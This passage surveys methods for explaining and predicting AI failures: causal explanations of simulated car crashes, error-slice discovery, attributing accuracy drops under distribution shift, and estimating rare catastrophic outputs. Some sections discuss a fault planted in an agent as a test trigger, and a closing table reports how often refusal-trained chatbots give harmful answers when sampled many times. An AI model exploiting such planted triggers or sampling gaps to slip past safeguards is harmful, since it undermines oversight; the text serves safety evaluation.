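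A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that still causes the same crash when all the others are gone. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full track prevents that crash. "Smallest" means that no part of the set would do the job alone, so one crash can have several explanations of each kind. These are some of the results in the example:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
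|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation of the crash. Removing 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1 can take its place. Removing 1 and 3 together does, so they are a necessary explanation, even though those two alone don't cause the crash. An investigator who removed one obstacle at a time would have concluded that neither 1 nor 3 mattered.

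On a real track, adding an obstacle can prevent the crash, since it may make the car steer away from the place where it would have crashed. If this could never happen, we could work out the necessary explanations from a complete list of the sufficient ones by choosing at least one obstacle from each. Because it can happen, neither kind of explanation automatically gives the other, and Yaacov and colleagues treat them as separate problems.

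Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 obstacles give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible tracks. Yaacov and colleagues instead use an approximate method based on each obstacle's degree of responsibility. In the usual definition, this is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other obstacles one must remove before removing this one makes a difference. Removing obstacle 6, which the car hits, is enough to prevent that crash, so its responsibility is 1. Removing obstacle 3 makes a difference only after obstacle 1 is gone, so its responsibility is ½.

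In two driving simulators, one simple and one more realistic, the approach prevented failures more often than earlier methods that don't use causal reasoning. It also took less computing time and produced better-quality changes. However, a necessary explanation, as defined here, only has to prevent the original kind of failure. If the car avoids obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 2, the outcome counts as different, so anyone repairing the system has to check that the new run is safe.

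Sufficient explanations are especially useful for rare failures. An engineer with a record of only one crash can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6, vary everything else and produce many more examples of the crash. The simulator has no randomness, so a single run shows whether a given track leads to the crash. This is easier than with a language model, where an investigator would have to compare rates over many runs and decide how large a change counts as preventing the behaviour.

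The method treats the network that steers the car as a black box, so it can identify the obstacles that lead to a crash but not why the network steers badly around them. It also considers only the changes that someone has included in the description of the scene. If a shadow on the road causes the crash, but the investigator can add and remove only obstacles, its explanations will not include the shadow.

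### Searching for a planted fault

Someone who has only watched an agent behave oddly now and then must find the situations in which it does so before varying them, whereas a crash investigator already knows which scene to vary. ASQ-IT (2025), a tool by Amitai, Amir and Avni, helps people search recordings of an agent's behaviour. A user describes a sequence of events, such as a car starting in the left lane and later changing to the right one, and the tool finds matching video clips. It translates the description into a formal language for statements about time, so the user doesn't need to know any logic.

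To test whether this helps, the researchers planted a fault in an agent, so that they knew the right answer, and asked people to find what triggered it. They compared users of ASQ-IT with people who watched highlight videos, which a program assembles from moments it rates as important. The ability to search helped people identify the faulty behaviour. A highlight video has to be short, so viewers may never see the trigger if the program doesn't rate it as important.

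Users can search only for things they think to ask about, and they find them only if they occur in the recordings. The clips also show what tends to come before the fault, which may not be what causes it. If the car always brakes suddenly after moving into the right lane, the cause might be the lane change or the slower traffic there. To find out, someone has to run the agent again with the right lane empty.

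## Explaining failures that cluster in groups of inputs

A company whose system is in daily use may collect thousands of errors, too many to investigate by editing one prompt at a time. It can instead look for groups of inputs on which the system fails unusually often, such as stop signs in snow. Researchers call such a group an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a definition in which the system's average error on the group must exceed its overall average by at least a chosen amount, and the members should have enough in common for a person to make sense of them. The search needs data that the system didn't train on, because a network often gets nearly all its training examples right, which leaves few errors to study.

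If errors have become more common since the company tested the system, the company can also estimate how much of the rise comes from each cause. Hard inputs may now come up more often, or the same inputs may now have different correct answers, and these causes need different repairs.

### How Domino finds and describes a group

When every record lists the relevant facts, such as the patient's age, researchers can compare error rates between groups directly. Pictures rarely come with such lists. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition in the training data already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it, and the networks learned to rely on the drain. As a result, they often fail on patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. The records may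 not mention whether a drain is visible, in which case researchers can't directly compare error rates for patients with and without one.

Domino looks for such groups in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, turns each picture into an embedding, much as a language model does with tokens. It does the same for text, so a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings.
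2. **Cluster.** Domino groups pictures that look alike to CLIP and that also have the same correct label and the same prediction. One group might contain X-rays without drains that the network wrongly called healthy.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase that best matches what remains. For photographs of birds at night, the subtraction removes "bird" and leaves something like "night".

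The second step fits a statistical model in which the match between a picture and a group is

size of the group × fit of the embedding × (fit of the label × fit of the prediction)^γ.

If γ is zero, Domino clusters by appearance alone. A larger γ makes the groups more uniform in their errors but may mix pictures that have little else in common.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a known failing group. Some groups were rare in training, some lacked a feature that usually went with the right answer, and some had many wrong labels. Domino missed the group in most cases, but its 36% success rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. In natural photographs, its first choice of phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

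CLIP's embeddings worked much better than the failing network's own activity, but the gap was much smaller for groups that involved a misleading feature. This makes sense, because a network that relies on a feature such as drains has to represent it. For other groups, CLIP's embeddings may capture a difference that the network doesn't represent. CLIP's phrase then describes what the pictures share, which may not be what caused the network to fail.

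### Descriptions written by language models

Domino can choose only from a fixed list of phrases. *HiBug2* (2025) contrasts methods that cluster inputs first with methods that first tag every input ("night", "snow", "crowded") and then search for combinations of tags with high error. Tags are easier to interpret, but even 100 tags give 161,700 combinations of three.

More recent methods use language models to propose which combinations to check. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) converts the classifier's internal activity into the same kind of embedding as text. For one class, such as collapsed lungs, it subtracts the average embedding of the pictures the classifier got wrong from the average of those it got right, and retrieves the sentences from medical reports that best match the difference. Many of these sentences mention chest tubes. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing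 any pictures, and suggests features that the classifier may depend on. For each feature, *LADDER* then checks whether errors are more common in pictures without it.

Patients without a tube may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see, so showing that the missing tube causes the failures would require a counterfactual experiment, such as editing the tube out of a picture.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to finding objects in pictures. A language model suggests conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model scores how well each condition fits each object. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. The researchers tested it on groups that three experts had defined from real errors. On average, 73% of the ten objects it ranked highest for each group belonged to that group, compared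 with 63% for the best rival method. But the researchers had replaced all predictions outside the defined groups with correct answers, which removed the unrelated errors that could mislead the methods in practice.

For language models, simply asking a model what the wrongly answered questions have in common may work better than clustering them first. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) took questions that people had already sorted by topic or skill, and picked the categories in which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then hid the categories and tried to recover them from the questions. GPT-4o, given all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5 on a five-point scale of agreement with the true categories. IntegrAI, which clusters the questions first,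 scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Asking GPT-4o directly did better on five of the seven sets of errors, tied on one and did worse on one.

A score of 4 usually meant a description was detailed enough to use, while a score of 3 often meant it left out something important. The scale measures only whether a method finds the known categories. Adding false ones doesn't lower the score, so a long list of guesses could score well.

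### When a good description is wrong

A person usually has to decide what a group means. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 people with some training in machine learning to describe groups of photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some consisted of random errors. The researchers then found new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

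| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown were no more reliable than the rest; 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools select errors. Suppose a network misses 10% of giraffes in every setting, and 300 photographs show giraffes near trees. The network will miss about 30 of these, and a tool can put 20 of the misses in one group. "Giraffes near trees" then describes every photograph in the group, even though the network does no worse near trees than elsewhere. A user could discover this by looking at the giraffes near trees that the network did detect, but the tool doesn't show most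 of them.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and their descriptions all matched for only a quarter of the groups from the two tools and all differed for 30%.

A description can also correctly identify a group that fails and still miss the cause. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) studied networks that first predict named attributes, such as "medium size", and then compute their answer only from those attributes. Researchers can change one predicted attribute and see how the answer changes. One network had to tell landbirds from waterbirds after training on photographs that mostly showed each kind in its usual surroundings. In one group of landbirds on water that it mistook for waterbirds, the network had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The water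 alone doesn't explain these errors, because the network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. Someone who looked only at the pictures would still have blamed the water and missed the mistake about size.

Descriptions from outside the network missed the cause in other ways. When a network misclassified a group of women as men, Domino described the group as "man", which only repeats the mistake, and another tool described it as "native".

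Konforti and colleagues' method found planted groups more accurately than its rivals in most tests, partly because it uses only errors, while some rivals also cluster correct answers. It works only on networks built around named attributes, and it can't name a cause that isn't one of those attributes. Their results also suggest that the few pictures tools usually show can misrepresent the cluster they come from. In a test on adding pairs of digits, 41% of the ten examples that Domino ranked highest in a cluster belonged to the planted group, compared with only 2% of all the examples in the cluster.

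Even imperfect descriptions can help people. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of where GPT-3.5 tends to fail, and 18 of them became better at judging when to use it. Some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions before and after the teaching. Participants became much worse on a few topics, including moral scenarios, where their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit.

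### Groups that appear by chance

When many groups are compared, one may stand out by luck, as can happen when trying many edits to a prompt. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the yeses and noes among the questions many times to measure how large a difference chance can produce. To pass, a property must also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions set aside for a second test.

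Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. The model got wrong 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. It confirmed six patterns in all, but five were versions of this one. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, although another tool found groups with high error rates in both.

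The public benchmarks may still have failing groups that JANUS missed, because the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of the same size and a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the difference less than 10% of the time. For the larger sample, the real difference had to reach about 36 points before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations.

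Testing rare groups takes far more data. An ordinary significance test needs about 200 examples from a group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% error rate there from a 40% rate elsewhere. If the group makes up 1% of inputs, the researcher must collect about 20,000 inputs, and more to test many groups. Someone may also have to decide which inputs belong to the group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this work by using a program to choose which examples a person should check. In tests on detecting toxic language, this gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels.

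### Splitting a rise in error

Suppose a diagnostic system meets common and rare cases in these proportions:

| | Share of common cases | Error on common cases | Share of rare cases | Error on rare cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 95% | 4% | 5% | 40% | 5.8% |
| In use | 70% | 4% | 30% | 50% | 17.8% |

The totals are weighted averages, like average fidelity. Error has risen by 12 percentage points for two reasons. Rare cases have become more common, which researchers call covariate shift. The system has also become less accurate on them, perhaps because of concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a new strain of a disease may mean that the same symptoms now point to a different diagnosis.

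To measure each contribution, we can make the changes one at a time. If only the mix changes, the error is 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 40% = 14.8%, so the mix adds 9 points and the changed relation adds the other 3. But if the relation changes first, the error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 6.3%, so the relation adds only 0.5 points and the mix adds 11.5.

The order in which we count the changes matters because each increases the effect of the other. The share of rare cases rose by 25 percentage points and the error on them rose by 10 points, so 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points of the rise in overall error exist only because both changes happened. We attribute all 2.5 points to whichever change we count second.

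Some methods test possible causes in a fixed order. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) examines models that predict whether borrowers will repay. It tests for changes in the mix of inputs first and attributes whatever remains to a decline in the model. That remainder includes all of the overlap between the causes and anything the earlier steps failed to measure.

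Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each cause's contribution over every order, so no one order has to be chosen. In the example, the mix gets (9 + 11.5)/2 = 10.25 points and the relation gets (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, so each gets half of the 2.5 points. With three causes there are six orders to average.

This is a fair way to divide the rise, but it doesn't predict the effect of a repair. The error would fall by 11.5 points if the company could return to the old mix, and by 3 if it kept the new mix but restored the old accuracy on rare cases. These figures add up to more than 12 because each includes the shared 2.5 points.

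### Using a causal diagram

Real inputs have many variables, and several may change at once. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use Shapley values to divide a change in performance among the variables. This requires estimating the error in situations that never occurred, such as the old relation with the new mix. To do so, they weight each training case by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. In the example, a rare case gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and a common one 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74, and the weighted average error is 14.8%, as before. When cases have too many variables for their frequencies to be counted, Zhang and colleagues estimate the weights by training classifiers to tell old cases from new ones.

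The method makes three main assumptions:

- Researchers know which variables cause which, and have measured all of them.
- The links in this causal diagram change independently of one another.
- Everything that occurs in use also occurred, at least sometimes, in training.

The causal diagram matters because the same data can fit different causal explanations. Suppose a model predicts flu from a cough, and flu season starts. If we treat flu as the cause of the cough, only the number of people with flu has changed. If we treat the cough as the starting point, both the number of people coughing and the chance that a cough means flu have changed. The model's error is the same in either case, but we would attribute it to one change under the first diagram and divide it between two under the second.

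Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, with many older patients removed, and tested it on data from hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age. When they added older patients from the Midwest to the training data, the drop shrank by 36.6%. This supports the attribution, though the extra data may also have helped in other ways.

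### Comparing only the shared cases

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, don't need a causal diagram or a complete match between old and new cases. They compare the old and new relations only on a "shared" mix of cases that are reasonably common in both settings. If a kind of case has frequency p in training and q in use, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to

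pq / (p + q).

In the diagnostic example, the shared mix has about 90.4% common cases and 9.6% rare ones. The method divides the 12 points into three parts:

1. Moving from the training mix to the shared mix, with the old relation, adds 1.66 points.
2. Changing the relation within the shared mix adds 0.96 points.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the mix in use, with the new relation, adds 9.38 points.

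The approaches therefore give quite different answers for the same data:

| Approach | Points due to the mix | Points due to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Change the relation first | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 10.25 | 1.75 |
| Shared mix | 11.04 | 0.96 |

These are all correct calculations of slightly different quantities, so a report that "the changed relation caused 3 points" means little unless it states the method.

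The split can still help researchers find the right repair. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, without data on their education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and only about 2 to a changed mix of people. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people with the same recorded inputs could have different chances of having a job. After the researchers added education to the data and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland also reached 70%. A relation may therefore appear to change only because the data omit something important.

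They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The third part accounted for nearly all of the loss, a correct sign that more data on older people was needed. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, more of the loss fell in the first part. Giving the older people more weight then raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

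Dividing an average performance loss among its causes can hide what happens in particular groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for groups with a large loss and traces each loss to a change in the mix of inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. An expert has to decide beforehand how large a group and a loss must be to count. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the few variables responsible for a changed relation.

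### Why new kinds of input defeat the split

Now suppose that 10% of the cases in use have a disease that didn't exist when the developers collected the training data, and the system gets 60% of them wrong. These cases add 6 points to the total error. To divide the 6 points, we would need to know how often the system would have been wrong about such cases under the old relation. There were no such cases then, so we can't estimate this from any data. If the system would have been wrong about none of them, the changed relation added all 6 points. If it would have been wrong about all of them, the changed relation reduced the error by 4 points.

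Zhang and colleagues' method fails here because calculating the weight of a new kind of case means dividing by a frequency of zero. Very rare kinds are also a problem. If a kind makes up 30% of the cases in use but only 5 of 10,000 training cases, each of those 5 gets a weight of 600, and one unusual record can change the result.

Cai and colleagues' method puts the loss on new cases in its third part, so a developer learns that the system does badly on them but not why. Even this requires some cases common to both settings. If a hospital replaces its scanner and every new image differs from every old one, there is no shared mix, and Cai and colleagues state that the split is then invalid. A program may still produce numbers, based on the few images that its classifier has the most trouble identifying as old or new. A developer therefore has reason to distrust the numbers when the classifier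 separates old images from new ones almost perfectly.

Describing the inputs less precisely can make two groups of them overlap. Scans from different machines may have nothing in common pixel by pixel, but the patients' ages will still overlap. The split by age is valid, but it counts the effect of the new scanner as a change in the relation between age and diagnosis.

Cai and colleagues found something similar in networks that classify land use from satellite pictures. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to represent old and new pictures in ways that are hard to tell apart. Both lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy on later pictures. The method attributed nearly all of the ordinary network's loss to the changed mix, but attributed only 1.7 points of the other network's loss to the mix and 5.3 to a changed relation. The training had shifted most of the loss from the mix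 to the relation without making the network more accurate.

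## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur

Dividing up a rise in error requires examples of the failures, but researchers can also estimate how likely a failure is before anyone has seen it. They can't tell a one-in-a-billion failure from an impossible one just by counting failures in a sample, but they may be able to calculate a failure's probability if they know how the system would produce it. Their estimate is therefore a test of how well they understand the system.

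The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. The calculation depends on the conditions being independent, and evidence for that has to come from studying the system. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

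### Too rare to count

The general problem has three parts: a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a property C, which is 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn at random from D.

Direct sampling runs the model on N random inputs and reports the share that show the behaviour. If the behaviour's probability is far below 1/N, that share is almost always zero. With 65,536 inputs, for example, the estimate is almost always zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

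Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a test with known answers. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output the most probable next token, so only the input was random. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and random English words. Each token was drawn independently. The behaviour was outputting one particular token.

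To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times per target, too few for direct sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

### Searching for the inputs and correcting for the search

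Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare behaviour by sampling inputs from a new distribution that makes the behaviour common, then weighting them to correct for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under D and q(x) under the new distribution, each sampled input that shows the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose a program that checks prescriptions gives dangerous advice whenever a form lists both drug A and drug B. Each drug appears on one form in 1,000, independently of the other, so the true probability is one in a million. We can instead generate 100 forms on which each drug appears half the time. About 25 will list both, and each of these counts as

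(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.000004.

The estimate is then 25 × 0.000004 / 100, or one in a million. Chance would typically move it up or down by about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 33 million forms to be as precise.

The method worked because we already suspected drugs A and B. Suppose the program also fails on forms that list both C and D, which are just as rare, and that we left those drugs at their normal frequency. The true probability of failure is now about two in a million, but our 100 forms will almost certainly include none with both C and D. The estimate will then still be about one in a million, half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show that we missed a kind of failure. Statisticians call importance sampling unbiased because its estimates are right on average over very many repetitions. Here the average is right only because about one repetition in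 10,000 would include a form with both C and D, which could raise that repetition's estimate to about 4%.

Wu and Hilton automated the search for suspicious inputs in two ways. Their first method, ITGIS, scores every possible token at every position by how much it tends to raise the model's score for the target token. It then changes the token's probability according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / T).

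The setting T controls how strongly the scores affect which tokens are sampled. If T is 1, a token that raises the target's score by 2 becomes about 7.4 times more common relative to one that has no effect. The scores depend on which other tokens are present, so the program alternates between sampling inputs and updating the scores.

ITGIS still draws each token independently, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target appears only if the last two tokens are the same. The other method, MHIS, scores whole inputs. It takes a random walk, proposing to replace one token at each step and accepting or rejecting the change so that inputs with a high score for the target come up more often.

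### Extrapolating from internal activity

Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the behaviour, and for some systems no feasible search will. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is computationally infeasible, but anyone who knows that the outputs behave as if they were random can still estimate the probability of any one string as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

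Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the behaviour. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the resulting internal activity, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. The simplest version fits a roughly bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates how often the gap would close.

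A more elaborate version, QLD, splits the activity just before the output into the part that lies along a single direction and the remainder. The direction is chosen because a relatively small change along it would produce the target. QLD then combines the first part from each sample with the remainder from each of the other samples, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

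Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is this large in one sample out of 1,000. Among 65,536 samples, about 66 have a large first part and about 66 have a large second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 have two large parts, so the estimated probability is one in a million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but QLD ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If the parts tend to be large together in extreme cases, the estimate will be too low.

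### Which method did best

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. These are the average penalties over the eight input distributions. The first row shows the best score possible from giving the same answer for every target, which is roughly what direct sampling amounts to here.

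| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best overall, and MHIS did better than ITGIS in the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The estimates were still rough. A penalty of 1.48 is equivalent to every estimate being about eleven times too high, or about four times too low. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, which suggests that its assumption of independence was the main problem.

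Several methods often gave estimates of zero, for which the penalty is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) argues that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. It proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalise underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

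They also introduced GA-AMLS, a method that estimates the probability in stages. It starts with many patterns of internal activity, drawn from a fitted distribution that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does. It keeps the patterns that come closest to producing the rare behaviour, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the patterns pass each stage and the behaviour is reached after six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

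The best method on the same three transformers depended on the penalty. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets. A method that overestimates may be better for someone checking for catastrophic failures, but its low penalty doesn't mean its estimates are more accurate.

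The comparison is weakest for the rarest outputs. At a probability of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion direct samples contain only about four examples of the output, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also point out that GA-AMLS and QLD may count patterns of activity that no real input could produce.

### Matching sampling by reasoning from the weights

ARC has since concentrated on estimates that don't rely on sampling. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network, not from the assumption that a sample is representative. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network is then run on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because no structural reason has been found for the other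 inputs to behave like those 100. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and with that explanation the mechanistic estimate would also be 1.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. In outline, for every network there is an explanation not much longer than the list of its weights. Given the weights and the explanation, a mechanistic procedure can estimate the average output in about the time it takes to run the network N times, with

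(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) / N.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from N random samples. An explanation could pass this test just by containing the average, so the full version requires accurate answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The argument for the principle is that any consistent departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and a rough calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Parts of the circuit may be correlated because they use the same inputs, which an explanation could point out. Or it may be that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but an explanation that identified the ten bits would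 let the procedure check every combination, which takes less work than sampling.

This is an argument from plausibility, and "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. The principle also guarantees only that an explanation exists, so ARC has a second version where a program builds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

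The tiny networks in AlgZoo show what success would look like. Hilton treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how accurate it is. The smallest network discussed has ten weights and has to find the second-largest of two numbers. From the weights, ARC's researchers worked out that on part of the input range it compares the numbers after multiplying each by a constant, and that the two constants differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. The share of inputs this close together is about

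1 / (2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000,

which is very close to the measured error rate. In this case, a single explanation gives the failure's frequency, its cause and the inputs on which it occurs. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the frequency alone.

The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on the network with 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers. The network with 432 weights finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that some of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest so far with one position left out, and they used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't interpret the dense connections of most of the other neurons, and small errors in the researchers' approximations add up.

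They can therefore partly explain how the network gets answers right, but can't derive from that explanation how often it gets them wrong. Hilton has set an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be close by luck, so entrants should test their method on many copies of the network with random changes to the weights.

### Networks with random weights

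ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training, and each input was a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it.

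A single neuron illustrates how an average can be calculated without sampling. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it applies ReLU, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input again roughly follows a bell curve. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the activity from layer to layer using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the next are the variances and the covariances between neurons, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

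Wu and colleagues checked the estimates against about 17 billion (2³⁴) direct samples. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions outperformed sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also proved that for any fixed depth, their best algorithm outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough, at least when the neurons apply polynomial functions.

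They also tested rare events by estimating the probability that a value near the end of the network exceeds 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. For events this rare, direct sampling with the same amount of arithmetic does worse than always guessing zero. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities nearly a hundred times lower.

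The algorithms need less arithmetic than sampling, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that they often take longer on a real computer, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. A more basic limit is that training gives a network structure that random weights lack. Particular departures from a bell curve may then matter, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this as "advice" that a program updates at every step of training, but it hasn't yet shown how.

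If that worked, developers could train a network to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event that had never occurred in any sample. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used only calculated estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC also wants to use mechanistic explanations to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons.

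### Rare answers to a fixed question

Unlike these tests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines whole answers written by chatbots. It keeps the question fixed and studies how the answers vary at random. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them, and used no tricks to get around the refusals. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

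| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

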